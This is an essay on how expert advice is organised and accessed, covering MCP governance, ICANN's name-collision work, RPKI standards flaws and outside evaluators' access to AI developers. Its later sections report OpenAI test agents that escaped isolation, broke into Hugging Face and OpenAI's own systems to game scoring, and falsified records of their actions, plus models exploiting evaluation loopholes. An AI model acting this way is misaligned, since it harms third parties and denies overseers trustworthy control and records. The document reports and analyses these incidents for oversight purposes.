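The protocols that connect AI agents to other software show that engineers can organise similar technical work in different ways. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets agents use external tools, in November 2024. A year later it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compared the Agentic AI Foundation's rules with those of the IETF.

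At the foundation, influence depends on the level of membership a company pays for. The eight "platinum" members (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) each appoint one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The charter allows no more than eight, so another company cannot buy a platinum membership. All the members one level down share a single board seat, and those below them have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto changes to the charter, an increase in the number of platinum members or the admission of new projects.

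The protocol has its own leaders, two lead maintainers who have final authority and hold their positions for life. Only they can propose changes to how the project governs itself, and contributors cannot remove them. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project that also belongs to the Linux Foundation, has a similar structure but lets a large majority of its core maintainers dismiss the lead maintainer. At the IETF, committees drawn by lot from active contributors choose the leaders and can remove them.

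Critics say companies have captured the IETF by paying staff to take part. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis of 2010 to 2019 in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts. Others have found that a confrontational style of argument drives away people from nonprofit organisations. These findings show that a few people do much of the work, which is common in volunteer projects, and that some outsiders feel unwelcome, but not that the resulting protocols favour particular companies against users' interests.

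Bucknall and colleagues are concerned that if someone at the Agentic AI Foundation abused its powers, the wider community could do little about it. They do not claim that anyone has. The foundation has no published policy on conflicts of interest. Dissatisfied developers could copy the protocol and start a rival, but most of the companies that might support one already back the original.

In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that the protocol's official software passed certain commands to a computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who altered a configuration file could run any code. It proposed that the software launch only verified programs. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in the protocol, because its design assumes that configuration files are trustworthy, and that application developers were responsible for adding safeguards. The proposed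 fix would have broken every existing server launched by such commands.

Anthropic may have been right, since engineers often refuse changes that would break thousands of working systems. But its answer left the work of protection to other people, and one of the two people who make the final decisions about the protocol is a company employee. At the IETF, an engineer who lost this argument could appeal to two further bodies whose members don't owe their positions to the company. If developers funded an advisory panel on AI risk in return for seats, a regulator would be in the same position as OX Security, with no independent person to ask whether an answer was technically sound or just convenient for the developers.

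## Whether the technical advice is sound

ICANN has specialists who can judge whether an answer is technically sound. Its security committee, SSAC, has warned since 2010 about name collisions, which happen when ICANN creates a top-level domain that private networks already use. Companies wanted to launch new domains, experts with no power to stop them thought some could do harm, and ICANN had to judge how seriously to take the warning. A frontier AI regulator would face a similar situation.

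### How a name collides

Suppose a company calls its email server mail.corp. The name works inside the company because the company's own name server maps it to the right machine. Nobody has created a .corp domain on the public Internet. When an employee opens a laptop in a hotel, the laptop looks up mail.corp through the public system instead. The query reaches the root servers, which hold the master list of top-level domains, and they reply that .corp does not exist. The email program just shows an error.

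If ICANN then creates .corp and a stranger registers mail.corp, the same lookup returns an address, and the laptop connects to the stranger's server. Some programs send a username and password with the connection request, so the stranger could collect them without breaking into anything. The company was careless to use a name it did not own, but this did no damage until ICANN changed the public list.

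### From the first warning to three refused names

SSAC raised the problem more than a year before ICANN opened applications for new domains in January 2012. SSAC's *Invalid Top Level Domain Queries at the Root Level* (2010) cited measurements in which more than a quarter of the root servers' answers over 24 hours were "no such domain". The ten most popular non-existent domains accounted for a tenth of all queries. Names that came up often included .local, .home, .corp and .belkin, the name of a company that makes home routers. George Kirikos had argued in a 2009 online article that ICANN should reserve the most popular of these names, and SSAC cited the article and listed him as a contributor.

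SSAC asked ICANN to study the stray queries, warn the organisations sending them, alert applicants, and agree with the community on principles for prohibiting some names. But its formal finding was about the extra traffic a new registry might have to handle, and it called the results for users "unpredictable" without saying how bad they could be. A Board member who read the report quickly could have thought it was about server capacity.

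ICANN did not publish a detailed study of collisions until August 2013, when it released one by Interisle Consulting Group. By then companies had paid $185,000 for each application, so heeding the warning had become expensive. In its response to ICANN's plan, *Neustar’s Proposal for New gTLD Collision Risk Mitigation* (CircleID, 2013), Neustar wrote that it had a "vested interest" in a secure system. It just as clearly had an interest in getting the new domains launched, because it was due to run the technical side for more than 350 applicants.

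Nearly all the proposed names had the problem to some degree. A 2013 CircleID analysis of yearly traffic samples found that even in the lowest year, 2006, about 91% of the names companies later applied for had already appeared in queries to the root. A few stray queries therefore did not show that a name was dangerous, and the debate shifted to how much harm each name would do.

In October 2013 a committee of the Board put off .home and .corp indefinitely. A month later SSAC (2013) broadly supported the plan and recommended that ICANN consider permanently reserving widely used private names. It also examined trial delegation, which means putting a name on the public Internet for a limited time to see what happens. Before any trial, SSAC wanted ICANN to decide what data to collect, who would run the trial, and who could remove the name and how. It noted that ICANN's process for editing the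 root zone was not designed for changes within minutes.

ICANN's first framework for managing collisions, approved in July 2014, added .mail to the deferred names. Other new domains had to begin with 90 days of "controlled interruption". During that time, every name under the new domain led to an address that points a computer back to itself, so a stray connection failed at once and sent no data to a stranger. An IT department whose system broke could look up the unusual address and learn why. In 2018 the Board turned down the applications for .home, .corp and .mail and offered refunds.

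### The studies and the Board's answer

The Board had asked SSAC in November 2017 to study the problem so that future rounds of new domains would be safe. SSAC set up a discussion group of 26 people, 15 from SSAC and 11 from elsewhere in the ICANN community. In *Name Collisions*, Galvin counts 142 open teleconferences, 36 observers and three public consultations. The group published its first study in 2020 and finished the second in April 2024.

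The second study found that the names with the most stray traffic are not always the most dangerous. Murphy (2024), in *home, .mail and .corp could get unbanned*, reports that the three refused names together receive more than 100 million queries a day. But the group traced most queries for .corp to the default settings of one widely used Microsoft product, which would be easier to fix than the many separate sources behind .home. At least six domains, including .dev and .office, had drawn more stray traffic than .mail before their launch but caused very few reported problems afterwards. The group therefore advised against a fixed list of forbidden names and proposed testing each name.

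SSAC (2024) endorsed the study in May and argued that ICANN should run the tests itself. Under the 2014 framework, each registry handled collisions after winning its domain, and registries vary in skill and in how much they want to find a problem. ICANN's staff had legal concerns, because a test that receives stray connections may also receive personal data. SSAC replied that the data would leak anyway once a registry opened the domain, and that whoever received it might have no duty to protect it. If the Board decided against the tests, SSAC wanted it to tell registries and others explicitly that it was passing the risk on to them.

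On 7 September 2024 the Board accepted SSAC's advice and every recommendation in the study except the one to put .corp, .home and .mail through the new tests. In a letter to SSAC's chair, ICANN (2024) reaffirmed the 2018 refusal of those names and said that the companies that had applied for them would get no priority in later rounds. The letter cites no new technical evidence against the names. The Board may have been more cautious than its experts, but refusing also kept it out of an old commercial dispute. *New gTLD application fee rises by thousands after collision call* (Murphy, 2024) reports that Google and Amazon were the only applicants that had not taken their refunds.

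SSAC also checked how ICANN's staff carried out the Board's decision, and found four places where the draft rulebook for applicants did not match the framework the Board had accepted (SSAC, 2025). The draft did not make clear who would carry out the first assessment. It seemed to require a live test even for a name that already looked dangerous, listed only data from the domain name system, and named four test methods as if ICANN could never use others. The procedures ICANN published in January 2026 fixed most of these problems. They let assessors stop a dangerous name before a live test, use any data they find appropriate, and add new methods.

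ICANN changed SSAC's proposal for who assesses a name's risk. SSAC proposed that a Technical Review Team advise the Board, which would decide. In ICANN's procedures, the team consists of ICANN staff, an outside panel does the first assessment, and a separate group of staff makes the final determination. SSAC helped design the test but has no part in running it. The dispute over the .org price caps is a reason to watch how ICANN's staff use this power.

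### Testing a name on the live Internet

Every name in the 2026 round must go through the new assessment. According to Murphy, the Board estimates that it costs about $5,000 per application.

| Stage | Who carries it out | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | An outside panel, with ICANN's technical staff reviewing its work | The name goes to a live test or onto a list of high-risk names |
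| Temporary delegation (the live test) | ICANN's technical staff and a hired operator | The name passes after 90 to 365 days, or staff remove it early as high-risk |
| Mitigation plan, for high-risk names only | The applicant, with an expert panel judging the plan | The name goes forward if the plan is convincing; the applicant has at most two years to carry it out |

Under ICANN's *Name Collision Initial Assessment* (2026), a panelist first looks at how many stray queries a name receives and whether the number has changed over time. If there are more than a few, at least two panelists investigate where the queries come from and whether hospitals, power companies or other essential organisations rely on the name. They also consider whether someone has faked the traffic to stop an application, which a rival could easily do by sending queries for the name. The panel's coordinator must consider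 conflicts of interest when assigning the work.

A name that passes goes into the public root zone for a while, under the control of an operator working for ICANN. Suppose someone has applied for .warehouse, and a retailer already uses stock.warehouse for its inventory system. ICANN's *Temporary Delegation* (2026) gives the review team four ways to handle the retailer's stray requests:

- With no interruption, the operator records the requests and the retailer notices nothing.
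- Controlled interruption works as it has since 2014, so the inventory program fails and someone has to find out why.
- Visible interruption directs the computer to the operator's own server, where the operator can see what kind of program is calling.
- Visible interruption with notification adds a message for the user, though many programs have no means of displaying one.

The team learns more from the more intrusive methods, but they also disrupt more systems and expose more personal data. The team can switch methods during the test. If it concludes that the name is causing serious harm, it asks for the name to be urgently removed from the root zone. Names enter the test gradually so that the root zone grows by no more than about 5% a month.

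When the testing happens may matter more than how it is done. Until now, ICANN signed a contract with a registry first and looked for collisions afterwards. Murphy points out that under the new system no company has a contract for the name during the test, so ICANN can remove the name quickly without damaging a business or inviting a lawsuit. An AI model that outsiders test before release could be withdrawn in the same way, except that the developer may already have promised it to customers and investors.

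CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reported on 17 November 2026 that the evaluation of names, including the collision assessment, had begun. It is therefore too early to know how well the live test works.

### What made the advice good

SSAC was right that private networks depended on names they did not own. A draft of ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) says that controlled interruption worked as a warning, and that its effects on the systems it disrupted ranged from mild to severe. It is less certain how dangerous .corp, .home and .mail would have been, because ICANN never created them. The quiet launches of .dev and .office suggest that traffic counts exaggerated the danger, but this is weak evidence, since a company whose email breaks may never learn that it can complain to ICANN.

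It helped that SSAC only had to say what would happen to existing systems if a particular name went live, not whether the Internet needed more domains, a question that divided trademark owners from registries. Much of the answer was also measurable. Root server operators jointly record traffic for about two days each year in an exercise called Day in the Life of the Internet, so the basic data did not come from the companies that wanted the domains.

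SSAC's working method makes its advice fairly easy to check. Members take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. A document has consensus when its listed authors agree on the text and no other member has a final objection. SSAC names the people who worked on it, links to their statements of interest, and lists anyone who withdrew. Members who disagree can say so under their own names.

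In 2013 two SSAC members, KC Claffy and Paul Vixie, wrote that some new domains would put users at a risk nobody could measure with the data available, and that the proposed trials might not work. Their larger complaint was that some committee members sat on ICANN's Board or worked for companies that stood to profit from the new domains. Because SSAC works by consensus, they argued, no report would ever contain anything harmful to ICANN or those companies. They recalled that when SSAC examined a disruptive change by Verisign in 2003, Verisign's employees had stepped aside. In 2013 only one member, David Conrad, withdrew, because of an indirect contract with ICANN.

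The 2013 advice counts somewhat against their prediction. Permanently reserving .home and .corp would have ended 17 applications, some from very large companies. But SSAC also generally supported a plan that let most other domains go ahead, which was what the industry needed most. In 2024 nobody withdrew from the advice, although one recommendation it endorsed could have brought the three refused names back into consideration. Readers can use the disclosures to look up who might have gained from this, but not to tell whether those interests affected the text.

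SSAC's advice also doesn't need approval from the interest groups that make ICANN's policy. In this respect, the case supports relying on independent experts more than including every interest group. Openness still contributed something, since Kirikos had made his argument in public before SSAC took it up, and the discussion group included outsiders. SSAC credits the group as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the outsiders changed any of the conclusions.

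### Severity, objections and fading data

SSAC and the discussion group never settled how much risk is too much. In 2010, SSAC asked for a traffic threshold at which ICANN would warn applicants, but ICANN's *High-risk String Classification Model* (2026) notes that earlier work on collisions did not address when a name should count as high-risk. The model classifies a name as high-risk if severe, widespread and lasting harm is "likely", which it defines as a subjective probability of at least 66%. Its examples include a cash register failure that closes about 1,000 supermarkets, and hundreds of thousands of home routers needing manual repair.

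One commenter, Joyeeta Sen Rimpee, objected that different assessors would apply the 66% figure differently. ICANN replied in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) that such figures are standard in risk management and that written reasons, a second panelist and staff review would keep assessments consistent. These precautions will help, but two competent people can still estimate the probability from the same queries at 60% and 70%, which would lead to opposite results. A threshold also reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that.

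SSAC and ICANN had already disagreed about severity in 2014. SSAC advised ICANN to widen the range of situations that would trigger an emergency response, giving critical infrastructure, key economic processes and national security as examples. ICANN rejected this advice, according to its tracking page, *SSAC Comment Concerning JAS Phase One Report*. Twelve years later, ICANN's model treats damage to power, water, hospitals, banks and food supplies as grounds for holding a name back. The model covers decisions about launching a domain, not emergencies after launch, but it suggests that SSAC had a reasonable idea of what was at stake.

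Most of the other objections to the 2026 procedures came from people who thought the tests were too slow or too uncertain. Benson King'Ori Mugure wanted names with almost no stray traffic to skip the live test, and wanted staff to publish in advance their criteria for withdrawing a name. ICANN answered that staff cannot predict everything that will happen after a launch from data collected before it, and that fixed criteria would stop them from adapting. The registries asked ICANN to take the most important measurements before the yearly traffic recording, so that outsiders would have less chance to distort them. They also asked ICANN to explain why any test runs longer than 90 days, and ICANN said it would consider this.

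ICANN changed nothing else. Unlike in the .org case, it answered the objections point by point and could cite a formal decision by the Board. But only four people or organisations commented, which is little review for a procedure that governs 1,610 applications. One reason may be that ICANN told applicants in *Name Collision* (2025) that only three of about 1,400 names in the previous round turned out to be high-risk.

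Measuring collisions is also getting harder, partly because of improvements in privacy. A computer's query for mail.corp used to reach the root servers in full. Many name servers now send the root only the last part, "corp", so researchers can no longer see what kind of service the user wanted. Name servers also store signed answers about which names don't exist and use them to answer later queries without querying the root. SSAC says root-server data alone is therefore no longer enough and understates the danger, which is a large part of its case for live tests.

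Some collisions don't show up in this data early enough to prevent harm. People can already buy names in blockchain systems that look just like ordinary domain names. If .example later became a public domain, a thief could register mywallet.example and put up a copy of the site that uses that name in the blockchain system. Someone who typed the name into an ordinary browser could then reach the thief's copy. The Ethereum Name Service, which runs one of these systems, told ICANN that the framework has no way to assess this risk. ICANN replied that such use might show up in its traffic data and that assessors may consult other sources, but that it saw no need for a separate category.

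Advisers on frontier AI would face similar but worse difficulties. A test for collisions still measures the same thing when technology hides part of the evidence, but a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may no longer reveal much about a new model that can use tools the test's designers did not foresee.

### What open review misses

SSAC relies on a small group of specialists, while the IETF relies on open review. A study of routing security shows how much open review can miss.

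Networks announce to each other which Internet addresses they can reach, and by default they accept these announcements without checking them. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can draw away their traffic. Engineers designed the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to prevent this. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks run a program called a validator, which checks the signatures so that their routers can identify suspect announcements. About 50 IETF documents describe how the system should work.

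Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, looked for mistakes in those documents by starting from problems that had arisen in practice. They collected known vulnerabilities and bug reports, downloaded more than 400,000 real files, and fed about 20 million artificial test files to the three leading validators to see where their results differed. They then traced each problem to see whether the programmers had made a mistake or had followed a faulty instruction.

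They found 12 flaws in the standards, eight of them new. Of 52 known vulnerabilities, 24 came from the standards themselves, though earlier researchers had mostly blamed programmers. One document forbids certificates from containing any extension it doesn't mention, but later allows software to ignore extensions the software doesn't recognise. Someone had reported this contradiction to the IETF, but it is still there. Confusion over extensions once left about 6,000 blocks of Amazon's addresses unvalidated.

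Another document, from 2018, describes a less strict way to check certificates. One of the three validators rejects certificates that use this method, and another handles them incorrectly. If Europe's address registry switched to it to make its records more robust, all of those records would become invalid for anyone using either validator.

Jacobsen and colleagues count every disagreement between validators as a security weakness, even if nobody knows how to exploit it. They argue that the system exists to give everyone the same answer, but counting this way makes the problem look larger than counting only usable attacks would. They also didn't compare open standards with ones written by a closed group, so their results don't show that open review is worse. Openness helped their research, because they could read all the texts, programs and bug reports.

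Their results do show that reading alone can miss mistakes. Reviewers went through these documents over many years, but the contradictions between the documents became obvious only when someone ran several programs on the same input. A panel that reads a developer's safety documents one at a time would probably miss the same kind of mistake. It would need to test the model, preferably with two teams working separately, because differences between their results would show where the instructions or measurements were unclear.

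### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing frontier AI has to SSAC's studies. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and companies and civil society groups also send comments. The writers decide how to respond to the comments, so neither a government nor a developer can block a sentence.

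This gives the report the same separation from interested parties that helped SSAC, but its question is far wider. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them, and it summarises published research instead of testing models. The evidence often supports several answers, so the report describes the range of opinion. The first edition, for example, explained that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more useful than a vague compromise, but readers can't tell how many of the experts hold each view, whereas SSAC's readers could see that Claffy and Vixie had objected and why.

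The first edition also showed how quickly such a report can become outdated. The writers had already finished it when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which did much better on difficult reasoning tests. Bengio had to add a note about o3 before the report came out in January 2025. The team then began publishing short updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, described rapid progress in mathematics, coding and science. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The second, in November, reported that safeguards were improving, but that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model reads still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts.

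The February 2026 edition warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable. It also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways. Five months later, the agents in OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face, and the UN's scientific panel took a much less reassuring view. The incident was not a lasting loss of control, which is what the report meant by the term. Still, a regulator who remembered only the reassuring judgement would have been badly prepared in July. The warning about loopholes was a reason to check how developers were isolating their tests.

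Agreement between the UN panel and the AI Safety Report is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio has a leading role in both, as he had in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. He is an obvious choice for each, but a regulator who consults all three is partly relying on the same person's judgment each time. Similarly, SSAC endorsed a study by a group in which its own members were a majority.

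The report's breadth also limits how a regulator can use it. SSAC's advice led to a procedure for deciding whether a particular name could go live. A regulator can learn from a yearly review of the whole field which dangers to look for, but not whether next month's model has them. To find that out, the regulator would have to ask its own advisers a much narrower question, such as whether the model can get out of a specified test environment, and let them test it.

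## What advisers can see when developers hold the evidence

Outsiders can measure many Internet risks without asking the companies involved. Root server operators recorded the stray queries that SSAC used to study name collisions. Microsoft researchers found the weakness in the NSA's random number generator by reading a published standard, and the team that tested routing security downloaded the validators and ran them. Anyone who doubted these results could repeat the work.

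Advisers on frontier AI can do something similar with models that are already on sale or whose weights are public. But developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Only the developer knows the details of how it trained a model, and those details may explain why the model misbehaves. When an AI agent does something dangerous during a test, the record of its actions is on the developer's computers.

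ICANN, too, withheld nearly all its internal documents about the .org price caps, but outsiders could still read the contracts and the public comments. An outsider who wants to know what an unreleased model can do may have nothing comparable to read.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

If AI is speeding up the development of AI, regulators will have less time to prepare for each new model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, studied whether this was happening at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews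 and saw internal data on training compute, headcount, staff use of AI and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not try them.

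Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence readers can see comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

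METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Someone working only from public information could easily have missed the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the released models alone would also fit a single jump, from the model Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies.

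#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are missing too. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

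METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Readers can still check whether the published numbers fit together, as Cotra did. If overall progress doubled while training compute grew at its old rate, software must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement varies with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

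In informal polls where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but she had to assume several of the inputs, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Her calculation therefore makes METR's conclusion more plausible but doesn't replace the evidence that Anthropic removed.

#### The August risk report

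METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one of the private indicators, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

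As a measurement, 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, observed or expected, that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already. An adviser who had only the public report in August would have had little reason to ask whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

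Evaluators can do useful work with less access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it cited a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Noticing such flaws requires skill in reading arguments, which members of a multistakeholder body could apply without seeing confidential information.

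### Inside OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested whether outsiders could establish afterwards what had happened in an incident. OpenAI let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra, investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

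They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

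The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. Future investigators will therefore have to check whether these records, their main source of evidence, are accurate.

Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. On the third visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. A committee that received a single briefing would probably not have caught the mistake.

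OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat, all of which a regulator would want to know about. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR similarly noted in November that it could lose access to companies by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, but a less confident evaluator might have kept quiet.

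The Decoder reported that METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, for example whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour. These investigations would require access to training records, which developers guard closely.

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

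| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators saw | What the developer could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (August) | Over 1,000 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, during six days on site | Non-public information, but not the outline of the terms | Some figures, and all but thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment (October) | The internal version of that report | Any passage, or the whole review | Nothing |
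| Research speed at Anthropic (November) | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the strictest terms but no redactions, probably because it contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. A regulator shouldn't judge an evaluator's access by the number of redactions in the published report.

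### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will explain what the documents mean. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) and other news reports had revealed that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the two sides gave conflicting accounts, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

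OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what they had done.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. According to a letter from the three researchers, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety, and they urged the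 company to keep its promise to allow outside monitors.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document against the rules, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell what happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's awkward questions. Developers and evaluators could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, who may speak and what they may hand over.

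### More members or more access

Anthropic made its redactions to keep information from other developers. A multistakeholder body would struggle to obtain this kind of evidence for the same reason, since other developers have seats on it. Even the UN's scientific panel includes four people who work mainly for large technology companies.

Leaving out the developers' employees would help, but each additional reader might still leak a document or later join a rival. A member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Hackers also target evaluators. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data, according to METR (2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both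 incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A committee of forty people working from their own universities and offices would be much harder to protect.

Anthropic prefers to give a few evaluators extensive access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), it announced "employee-like access" for METR and said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. It wants evaluators to publish their conclusions and reasons but not everything they see, since some of that information could help malicious actors or competitors.

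The drawback of this approach became clear when a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full November report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private. Byrne's argument is strong because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and the committee is not a competitor. Anthropic could still reasonably ask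 how the members and their staff would keep the document secure.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra objects to relying on evaluators' verdicts at all. She argues that the study of loss of control is too young to have settled methods, so two competent evaluators could see the same data and disagree. If evaluators publish their evidence, developers can copy one another's safety practices, and scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from rapid progress, can help set standards. Readers can also tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. Otherwise, a developer could choose the lenient one and get a verdict that looks just as authoritative.

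She accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. Her argument also applies less to narrow questions with an agreed test, where a regulator can publish the method and the result without revealing the developer's secrets. Few questions about loss of control are yet narrow enough and have an agreed test.

### What EU law lets the Commission demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model without waiting for an invitation. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to the source code if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk.

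The Commission may appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, so advisers can take part directly. These experts must be independent of AI developers and may come from the EU's scientific panel, whose alerts can also prompt an evaluation. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets. METR already gives the Commission's AI Office technical help, so some of its staff might end up working with legal backing instead of a company's permission.

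The Commission's powers are weakest before a model is released, when outsiders know least about it. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. One of its recitals suggests that a model doesn't count as on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could use this to argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased research model. The Commission could answer that a model which helps to build a commercial product is essential to it, or that a test in which agents break into another company's servers has become a real-world event. Courts will probably have to settle these arguments.

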